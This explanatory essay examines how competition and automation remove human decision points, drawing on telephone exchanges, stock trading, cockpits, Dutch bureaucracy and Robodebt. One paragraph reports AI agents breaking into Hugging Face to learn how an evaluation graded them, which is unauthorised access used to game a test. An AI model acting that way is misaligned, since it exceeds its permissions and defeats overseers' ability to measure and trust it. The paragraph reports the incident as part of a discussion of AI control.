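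### Removing a step without any firm failing

A practice can disappear without any firms going out of business. Suppose that each year, a fifth of the insurers that still have people review claims copy the ones that don't. The share with human review then falls from half to a tenth in a little over seven years. Managers can also remove a step because they expect it to become expensive, before they have lost any customers.

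Imitation is likely to be biased against human review. A manager can see a rival's lower staff costs and faster payments, but the errors that the missing reviewers would have caught are scattered and may take years to surface. *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* (Molho, Peña and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which groups clearly improved a technology over time when participants could easily judge how well it worked, but showed only weak signs of improvement when they couldn't. An insurer that copies whatever looks successful could therefore drop a review worth keeping.

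Competition can push firms into such a choice even when they would all prefer otherwise. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each decide how much of their workforce to replace. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm, but the firm that laid them off keeps the whole saving. Suppose ten equal firms share a market. When one automates, it saves $100,000, but the ten firms together lose $150,000 in profits, or $15,000 each. Each firm therefore gains $85,000 by automating, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves $100,000 but loses $150,000.

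The paper is about jobs and consumer spending, and its conclusion depends a good deal on how soon laid-off workers find other work. But trust could work the same way. If customers can't tell which insurers check their claims, an insurer that stops checking keeps the saving and shares the damage to the industry's reputation with other insurers.

### Public agencies rarely die

A tax office can't lose its customers to a better tax office. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that, of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 were still there fifty years later. David Lewis (2002) challenged this with a broader count, finding that 62 per cent of the agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. But he also found that agencies were more likely to close after political power changed hands, so an agency may close because the new government dislikes its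 purpose, however well it makes decisions.

Selection on the practices of agencies is weaker still. A benefits office that takes twice as long as necessary can go on doing so for decades. Molho and colleagues expect institutions to adapt more slowly than technologies, for several reasons. One person can try out a new tool, but a new rule works only if many people adopt it together, so there are fewer variants to choose from. A rule's effects also take longer to appear, and people with different interests disagree about whether it succeeded. The review covers norms and institutions in general and has no data on agencies, though its reasoning seems to fit them.

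Most of the pressures on states that Kulveit and colleagues describe can remove human decisions without any agency closing. Governments compete with other governments, above all militarily, and they want to save money. They may also prefer officials who don't build up power of their own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, a motive that requires no competition. A minister who finds human discretion inconvenient can end it across a whole country with one instruction. Human decisions may therefore last longer in government than in business but disappear more suddenly, and with no rival agency still using them, it would be harder to see what had been lost.

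### When competition protects a slow check

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that the organisations that survive are often ones that find it hard to change. Customers, investors and courts want organisations to be reliable, producing the same quality again and again. They also want them to be accountable, able to reconstruct how a decision was made and show that it followed sensible rules. An organisation can do both only if its structure stays much the same from day to day. The routines and habits that keep the structure stable also make it slow to change, so selection for reliability and accountability also favours inertia.

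According to this theory, changing the core of an organisation is also dangerous in itself, because old routines stop working before new ones have settled. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) found that Finnish newspapers were more likely to fail just after a major change, and that the danger faded with time.

The theory predicts that competition leads firms to keep some human checks. A bank that can explain who approved a loan and why may find it easier to attract depositors and satisfy auditors than a faster bank that can't. A hospital may lose patients if it stops having a surgeon confirm which knee to operate on. Organisations that keep such checks may outlive those that don't, even though the checks are slow.

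AI challenges this theory in two ways. Hannan and Freeman assumed that whatever makes an organisation repeat itself exactly also makes it hard to change. Software can apply the same rule to a million claims and a different rule the next morning, so a firm might become reliable without becoming slow. Software can also keep a more complete record than any human reviewer. Competition therefore protects the reviewer's role only if customers and courts also want somebody who can explain the decision and answer for it. Even then, the review that survives could be nominal, as at Cigna.

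Hannan and Freeman also defined inertia relative to the surroundings, so a structure is inert if the organisation changes it much more slowly than conditions around it change. A review procedure that a firm has always revised every two years may have been flexible in 2015 and may be badly inert now.

### How Darwinian is any of this?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich doubt that evolution is a good guide to how AI develops under competition. They are responding to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, whose argument differs from Kulveit's. Hendrycks claimed in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI selfish and hungry for power. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in success and inheritance. But they think a process becomes less Darwinian the more foresight directs it and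 the more its lineages borrow from one another, as companies do when they copy rivals' products. To them, AI development looks more like dog breeding. Many breeds are docile because breeders wanted docile dogs and didn't let aggressive ones reproduce.

Some writers cite aviation as evidence that competition needn't erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, helped by regulation so strict that some analysts think it has held the industry back.

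This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it is weaker against the case for gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on blind selection or selfish machines. If managers are the breeders, the outcome depends on what they want, and a manager who wants cheaper claims can deliberately remove the human reviewer. Foresight and copying make this faster, as in the seven-year example above. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can lead to results that none of the competitors intended. Their aviation case also depends on accidents that everyone hears about, and a wrongly refused blood test doesn't make the news the way a plane crash does.

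The objection does show that people are choosing, and could choose differently. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about research. They argue that nothing inherent in AI favours replacing people over helping them, and that the emphasis on replacement comes partly from economic incentives and partly the culture of computer science.

### AI as a normal technology

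In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will displace slow institutions. They agree that requiring a person to approve every action of an AI system would lose most of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight. People can also keep control, at a lower cost, through audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may access, and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold. They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI, mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

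Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety contributed to success. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. But the example covers only four companies, including Tesla, and a regulator rather than the market took away Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that races to cut safety were common in industries such as mining and meatpacking, where firms could pass the costs on to others. Regulation ended those races by making the firms bear the costs.

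In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) then wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI didn't use them. This counts against the claim that companies will control their AI well because it is good for business, at least for companies in a hurry. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also note that the public reacted fiercely while the harm was still fairly small, which is the kind of early correction their view predicts.

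They still hold their other main claim, that institutions change slowly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. Adoption figures partly fit this. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025, according to OECD numbers in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). That is fast growth, but about four in five firms still used no AI, and many of the rest probably did not use it to make decisions.

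Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it doesn't show that human decisions will survive, since gradual disempowerment is also expected to happen slowly. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep slow steps for their own sake either. They note that AI may find new medicines quickly while clinical trials still take years, and they treat this as a reason to ask how regulators could make trials faster. Widely recognized bottlenecks like this are obvious candidates for redesign. Narayanan (2026) also says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the whole framework holds unless something breaks the continuity, such as AI that keeps improving itself.

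### People who push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios lack the social mechanisms that would make them believable. In these scenarios, feedback only makes things worse and the public mostly looks on. But people who lost out to machines have organised in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Early choices can also lock a technology into one path, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge the country would use. Because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, human decisions might last in one place and vanish in another.

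Kulveit and colleagues do offer a mechanism, which is competition. They also explain why resistance might fail: companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. But neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong the resistance would be. The examples leave the matter open, because by Jedlička's account the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Differences between countries would protect human decisions only where a country could withstand falling behind its rivals, so it still matters how hard states compete.

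Hollywood's writers had more success than the machine-breakers. Their 2023 strike won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. The contract bound the major studios together, so none could gain an advantage over the others by dropping the rule. Few claims handlers can negotiate with every insurer at once.

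## What happened when telephone networks, stock exchanges and cockpits were automated?

Telephone companies, stock exchanges and airlines automated long enough ago to show what happens to human decisions when machines speed up the work around them. They faced very different levels of competition. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, had few rivals, while the New York Stock Exchange could lose an order to another market in a fraction of a second. Airlines compete for passengers, but regulators decide how many pilots an airliner needs.

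### Telephone operators

In an early telephone exchange, callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected the lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Most of the operator's decisions were small, but callers depended on them. According to a popular story, an operator in Kansas City was married to an undertaker and redirected calls meant for a rival undertaker, Almon Strowger. In 1889 Strowger invented a switch that connected calls without an operator.

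AT&T installed its first dial telephones 30 years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on California's Santa Catalina Island. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why automation took so long at a company that had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had studied automatic switching for decades.

One reason is that the early machines weren't good enough. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s showed no real savings or improvement in service, and machines took another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy.

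The other obstacle was that AT&T had built nearly everything else around its operators. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Telephone numbers were also meant to be spoken to an operator. In a city with several exchanges, a number consisted of an exchange's name and four digits, and callers couldn't dial a name until AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial, which let them dial the name's first three letters. AT&T also had to rewire exchanges, print new directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

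Feigenbaum and Gross model a firm with many activities, each of which involves a task of its own and one task that they all share. At AT&T the shared task was connecting calls. The cost of activity i is

g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·1(γ₀ = γᵢ)

where γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 if people still do it, and γᵢ is the same for the activity's own task. Automating both tasks saves α. Doing both in the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves a further β.

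Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. An activity then costs 0.85 when people do both tasks, 0.90 when machines do only the shared task, and 0.65 when machines do both. As with the genetic code, the difficulty lies in the partly changed stage, because automating the switchboard alone would raise costs even if the equipment were free. Automating everything would cut costs by nearly a quarter, before counting the price of the machines.

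Growth eventually forced AT&T to automate switching. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Manual switching became slower and less accurate in big cities, and the number of operators grew faster than the number of customers. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its staff. By then the switchboard limited the growth of the whole network, and AT&T could not easily replace it.

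AT&T began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917. Smaller places waited much longer.

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

Feigenbaum and Gross explain this pattern by assuming that savings grow with the number of possible connections. An exchange with 50,000 subscribers would then save about 2,500 times as much as one with 1,000, although it has only 50 times as many subscribers. Catalina had about 2,000 residents when its operators left.

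Entrenchment helps explain the first 30 years of delay better than the following 60. It protected the operators until AT&T had worked out how to replace everything that depended on them. After that, operators lasted longest where replacing them saved the least money. Small independent companies had adopted Strowger's switch well before AT&T, especially in rural areas where they struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. These companies probably also had less to rebuild.

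AT&T's monopoly could be another reason for the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it, because regulation let the company use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. They add that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show how quickly competing firms would have automated.

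Dial service removed the operator from local calls entirely. When a city switched to dial, the number of operators at its telephone companies fell by nearly half, and the companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and were older on average, probably because this work needed more experience. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that later generations of young women were no less likely to have jobs, but that operators who were working when the machines arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later.

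### The New York trading floor

Until October 2006, most trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was manual. A specialist on the trading floor ran an auction in each company's shares, matched buyers with sellers, and sometimes traded with their firm's money to steady the price. Electronic markets were faster, but a rule against "trade-throughs" (trades at a worse price than another market was quoting) made them wait for the floor.

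A trade-through happens when one market carries out an order at a worse price than another market is displaying. If a specialist in New York offered a share at $20.00 while an electronic market offered it at $20.01, the electronic market was not supposed to sell at its own price while the better offer stood. It could match the price, or it could send the order to New York and wait for a person to respond, and the offer might be gone by then.

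In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation NMS, which kept the ban on trade-throughs but protected only quotes available for immediate, automatic trading. Specialists could still take their time, but other markets no longer had to wait for them. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that nearly all commenters on the old protection for manual quotes thought it seriously outdated. It also documents how trading in NYSE-listed shares changed.

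| Trading in NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all markets | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |

By these figures, the NYSE's own volume fell only from about 1.7 billion to 1.5 billion shares a day. Its competitors took all of the market's growth and a little of the NYSE's existing business. Someone who counted only the trades on the NYSE would have missed most of the change, much as someone watching claims handlers might miss the claims that never reach them.

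Orders first bypassed the NYSE's specialists by going to other markets. The exchange then took people out of most ordinary trades, executing them in about 0.7 seconds, too fast for anyone to consider an order. It still lost two-thirds of its market share in under five years. Regulation NMS was an important cause, but the SEC also credits years of improvement in trading technology. The SEC cautions that the figures don't show whether long-term investors were better or worse off.

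Some people still work on the floor, where they help to set prices at the opening and close of trading. The exchange shut the floor in March 2020 because of Covid-19. The finance researchers Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch studied the closure and found that trading became more expensive and prices less accurate without these people, especially around the opening and close. At those times the exchange combines many orders into one auction, so a single human decision can cover many trades without delaying each one.

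### What happened when one exchange slowed down alone

The NYSE had also kept a way to slow trading in emergencies. If a share's price moved too far too quickly, a "liquidity replenishment point" paused automatic trading so that more buyers or sellers could come forward. Other markets did not have to stop trading the share at the same time.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. About 14 per cent of securities fell by 10 per cent or more from their price at 2:40 p.m., and some traded for as little as one cent. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, investigated whether the NYSE's slowdown had contributed.

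The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* give two opposing views of the slowdown in trading on the New York Stock Exchange. One is that it made the crash worse because orders went to other markets for immediate execution instead of waiting in New York. Few buyers were left in those markets, and Regulation NMS did not protect the NYSE's quotes while they were slow. The other is that the slowdown attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The preliminary report did not settle the matter, so we can't conclude that the slowdown caused the extreme prices, but it clearly could not make other markets wait.

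Chicago's futures exchange had more control because it was the only place to trade the E-mini, a popular contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price then rebounded. A single rebound doesn't prove the pause worked. Five seconds gives people little time to think, although computers can submit many new orders in that time.

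Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved trial rules that required every exchange to pause trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), the SEC said that a uniform pause would help markets find a price together and give investors time to trade at rational prices.

Exchanges later replaced these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down. It blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, as Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* explains. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading pauses. According to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*, the NYSE moved to retire its own mechanism before the new system took effect, though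 it told the SEC that the mechanism had long been "a key selling point".

A common pause can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. Sharp falls in the whole market trigger wider halts. In March 2020, US share trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 per cent.

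These halts give people a chance to influence what happens next, but none is strictly a human decision point, because trading resumes whether or not anyone has used the time to think.

### How the cockpit lost its flight engineer

In the 1950s a long-distance airliner might carry two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better radios and navigation equipment removed the need for the navigator and radio operator. The flight engineer stayed longer, managing the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure from a panel behind the pilots. If a pump failed, the engineer worked out which valves to open and which systems to shut down.

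Rules and contracts protected the flight engineer's job as automation took over more of the work. Until the mid-1960s, US regulations required a flight engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. Regulators then began to judge crew size by workload instead. At some airlines, pilots' unions kept a third crew member on the Boeing 737, which was designed for two. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that the new generation of airliners could fly safely with two pilots. The Boeing 767 entered service with a crew of two in 1982, and the much larger 747-400 followed in 1989.

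Flight engineers then disappeared gradually, one type of aircraft at a time, as airlines retired their older planes. An airliner can fly for decades, and moving the engineer's controls to the pilots' panels is expensive, so older planes kept their flight engineers long after regulators had accepted that new aircraft could fly without them.

### Why the remaining person becomes less able to step in

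With automation, pilots also spent less time flying by hand and more time watching machines, but they remained responsible if the machines failed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used research on industrial plants and examples from aviation to explain why this arrangement is unreliable.

Designers often automate a job because they consider people slow or prone to error. But they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, which may be the hardest ones. Operators get less practice, yet have to take over when something unusual goes wrong and the job demands the most skill. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the controls may react like a beginner, overcorrecting in one direction and then the other.

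Another problem is that an operator who must take over suddenly will probably have to act before understanding what is happening. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

Asking people to watch more carefully won't solve this. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Keeping a written log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

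It is even harder for operators to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. If the computer weighs more information in less time than they can, they cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

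Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator. But operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse unforeseen faults. Bainbridge thought that failures developing within seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

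The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits much of this account. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had less than three minutes to work out what had happened. The aircraft never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

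### Who decides in the last half-minute

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after a human and a machine gave opposite instructions. The jets had been approaching each other at the same height. One Swiss air traffic controller was working at two stations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the controller's warning system and the main telephone lines.

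Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without the controller. The two units exchange signals so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the DHL crew received one to descend. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, again told the Russian crew to descend. They followed the controller while the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

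German investigators of the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision reported in 2004 that the rules and manuals for TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months before the accident, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS.

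In late 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew reports the TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the danger has passed.

The rule bypasses the controller for less than a minute and otherwise leaves the controller's authority in place. Keeping a human decision in those seconds is hard to justify, because TCAS protects both aircraft only if both crews follow its recommendations. Controllers still influence whether aircraft get into such danger. At Überlingen, a second controller on duty and a working telephone could have made more difference than a right to overrule TCAS.

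### Could one pilot be enough?

Manufacturers have proposed reducing the crew again. Under one plan, one pilot would fly alone during parts of the cruise while the other slept. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls this extended minimum-crew operations. A more ambitious idea is to have only one pilot for the entire flight.

EASA began studying both ideas in 2021. In June 2025 it concluded that equal safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" using current cockpit designs, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). It wanted more research and new technology before going further. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, took this to mean the idea had stalled for now, FLYER reported.

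EASA did not rule out that one pilot could be as safe as two. It has described what a new cockpit might need, including better ways of reducing the pilot's workload. But if Bainbridge is right, a smarter cockpit may not be enough. If the pilot who is awake has little to do for hours, their attention may lapse. The other pilot would have to wake up and understand an emergency within minutes, without the quarter of an hour or more that plant operators used to give themselves.

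### What protected the human role

In all three industries, mixing human and automatic decisions created problems. Automating AT&T's switchboards without changing the work around them could have raised costs. When one stock exchange paused trading, orders could still go to others, and at Überlingen the two crews followed instructions from different sources. The solution each time was to make everyone work in the same way, but this did not always mean leaving the decision to the machine. For example, stock exchanges now pause together, which gives people time that no single exchange could have secured for them.

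People also kept much of the work that was hardest to automate, but that work did not keep them equally skilled. The remaining telephone operators handled long-distance calls and enquiries every day, and floor traders work an opening and a close every trading day, but pilots may go an entire career without facing a particular emergency. Bainbridge's warning applies far more strongly to the cockpit than to telephone networks or stock exchanges.

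The speed of change depended partly on whether customers could avoid the slow step. Telephone subscribers could rarely choose another network, and AT&T finished converting its exchanges 59 years after installing its first dial telephones. Brokers could send their next order to another market, and the NYSE lost most of its market share in less than five years. Passengers can choose another airline, but no large airline can offer them a cheaper flight with only one pilot.

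Regulators also placed the burden of proof differently. Under Regulation NMS, a quote lost its protection if a person had to respond to it, and nobody had to show that the person added nothing. In Europe, anyone who wants to remove the second pilot has to show that flying would be at least as safe without one.

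## What happened to officials' and professionals' judgement when paperwork was automated?

Europe's aviation regulator wanted proof before it would let airlines remove a pilot, but officials who decide on grants and fines have had much less protection. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands removed people from most decisions on student grants and traffic offences over about thirty years, without ever openly debating whether to do so.

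### From the counter to the screen to the system

The political scientist Michael Lipsky called public employees "street-level bureaucrats" if they deal directly with citizens and have a lot of freedom in what they grant or punish. The officials who once awarded Dutch student grants fit this description well. They knew many of the students, rang some of them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

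Offices began using computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Automating the printing forced them to formalise the earlier steps too, because a printed letter needs a fixed set of outcomes, fixed outcomes need a standard assessment, and a standard assessment needs the same information about everyone. By the early 1980s, officials could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. Bovens and Zouridis use the term "screen-level bureaucracy" for an office where people handle cases through a computer that does most of the assessing.

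The officials' judgement had already been a formality for some years when a 1986 law abolished it by setting out the assessment in detail. A new agency replaced the officials with staff who typed in forms, and no person assessed an application unless the student objected. When students began to enter their own data in the 1990s, the agency started to phase out the typists too. It was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, in which computers handle routine cases from beginning to end and staff design and manage the systems, run help desks or deal with objections.

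Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge made the final decision. Then a new law moved these offences out of criminal law, and a central agency began sending out fixed fines from camera data. A driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing could previously get a lower fine, but the new law didn't allow that.

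Discretion in these agencies moved to the people who turned the law into software, because they had to define vague terms and decide which facts counted. For instance, the designers of the student grant system built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's mistake affects everyone the rule covers, rather than only the people who deal with one prejudiced official.

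Bovens and Zouridis did not want to return to the old offices. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system gave full support. Most errors occurred when the system gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level office may be the worst of the three arrangements, even though a person at a screen can seem like a safe compromise between human and automatic decisions.

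Their argument covered only large agencies that apply legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and later research has complicated it. In his review *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), Aurélien Buffat concluded that technology can help officials use their discretion as well as restrict it, depending on the work and the organisation. Marlies van Eck's doctoral research, published in 2018, examined chains of automated decisions, in which one agency's computer relies on another's data. An error made in one agency can then affect decisions in others, and citizens struggle to find anyone who will correct it. *Automated discretion*, a later chapter by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, keeps the central claim that programmed rules now determine how an agency treats many citizens' cases.

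### How Robodebt turned a mismatch into a debt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared what welfare recipients said they had earned with what their employers told the tax office. A mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers read the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files and asked the recipients to explain. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the officers required employers to provide exact pay records.

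The Robodebt scheme removed this inquiry. From July 2015, the department used the tax office's figures as its main evidence of people's earnings. The first version, listed in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* as a "Manual Compliance Intervention" program, still used staff, but their involvement was no protection once the method was wrong. In 2016, an online system took over most of the work. It asked recipients to confirm or correct their income, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't, it could divide their annual income evenly across the year and calculate a debt. By late 2016, the system was starting about 20,000 cases a week.

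Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then has no work for the other half and correctly claims a benefit of 550 dollars a fortnight. The tax office records 26,000 dollars for the year, which averages to 1,000 dollars a fortnight. Under simplified rules, a recipient can earn 100 dollars a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Someone earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight would be entitled to a benefit of only 100 dollars. The system therefore calculates that the student was overpaid 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and owes 5,850 dollars, although the student owes nothing.

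Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission into the scheme, wrote for Austaxpolicy that the method was completely inconsistent with the policies Australian governments had followed since the 1980s. Students were especially at risk because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

According to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, the government claimed 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered over 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them, an average of about 2,000 dollars each. Mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices testified before the Royal Commission.

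Many people warned the government. The Department of Social Services said repeatedly in early 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. The proposal to cabinet left out the intended use of averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that in February 2017 an official, Colleen Taylor, emailed the head of Human Services about a "very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts. That July, the tax office asked for an assurance about how the department was using its data. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt, and the Department of Social Services left it as a draft.

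Some people with authority did exercise judgement. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging. But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the members had almost no influence over the rule that produced the debts. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the department didn't challenge them at a higher level, where a loss would have been harder to ignore.

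*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, points out that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It ran for three more years, until the government faced a lawsuit it could not avoid losing. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that the method had no lawful basis. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and about a week later it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement of 1.2 billion dollars.

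The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended putting a person back into at least one step, the removal of markers for vulnerable people from the agency's files. Some of these markers expired automatically, and the Commission wanted staff to contact the recipient before removing one.

### Officials who stayed but did not correct the system

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials kept examining individual cases and still did enormous harm. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials were not told why an application had scored so highly. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised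 the score. An official who opened a file knew that the model had scored it as high risk, but could not judge whether the reason was a good one.

The authority also read the law extremely strictly. If a parent received 10,000 euros in benefits but paid only 900 euros of a required 1,000-euro contribution, it could demand the full 10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. An official who disagreed with a demand had little room to reduce it, and the law contained no general hardship clause until 2020. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses 18 years earlier, so that citizens could point out circumstances the software didn't cover.

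In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary committee published its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of families had suffered, many of them through debts they could not repay.

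Software was only partly to blame. Some of the worst cases came from a fraud team that suspected whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the strict reading of the law predated the risk model. The committee criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as officials. More human involvement of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the people involved suspected the same parents the system flagged or lacked the power to act on their doubts.

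### Ten thousand affidavits a month

In about half of US states, a lender needs a court's permission to take a house from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by somebody who claims personal knowledge of the facts. This was manageable while foreclosures were rare. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, mortgage companies needed enormous numbers of affidavits and set up teams of employees to sign them, a practice that became known as "robo-signing".

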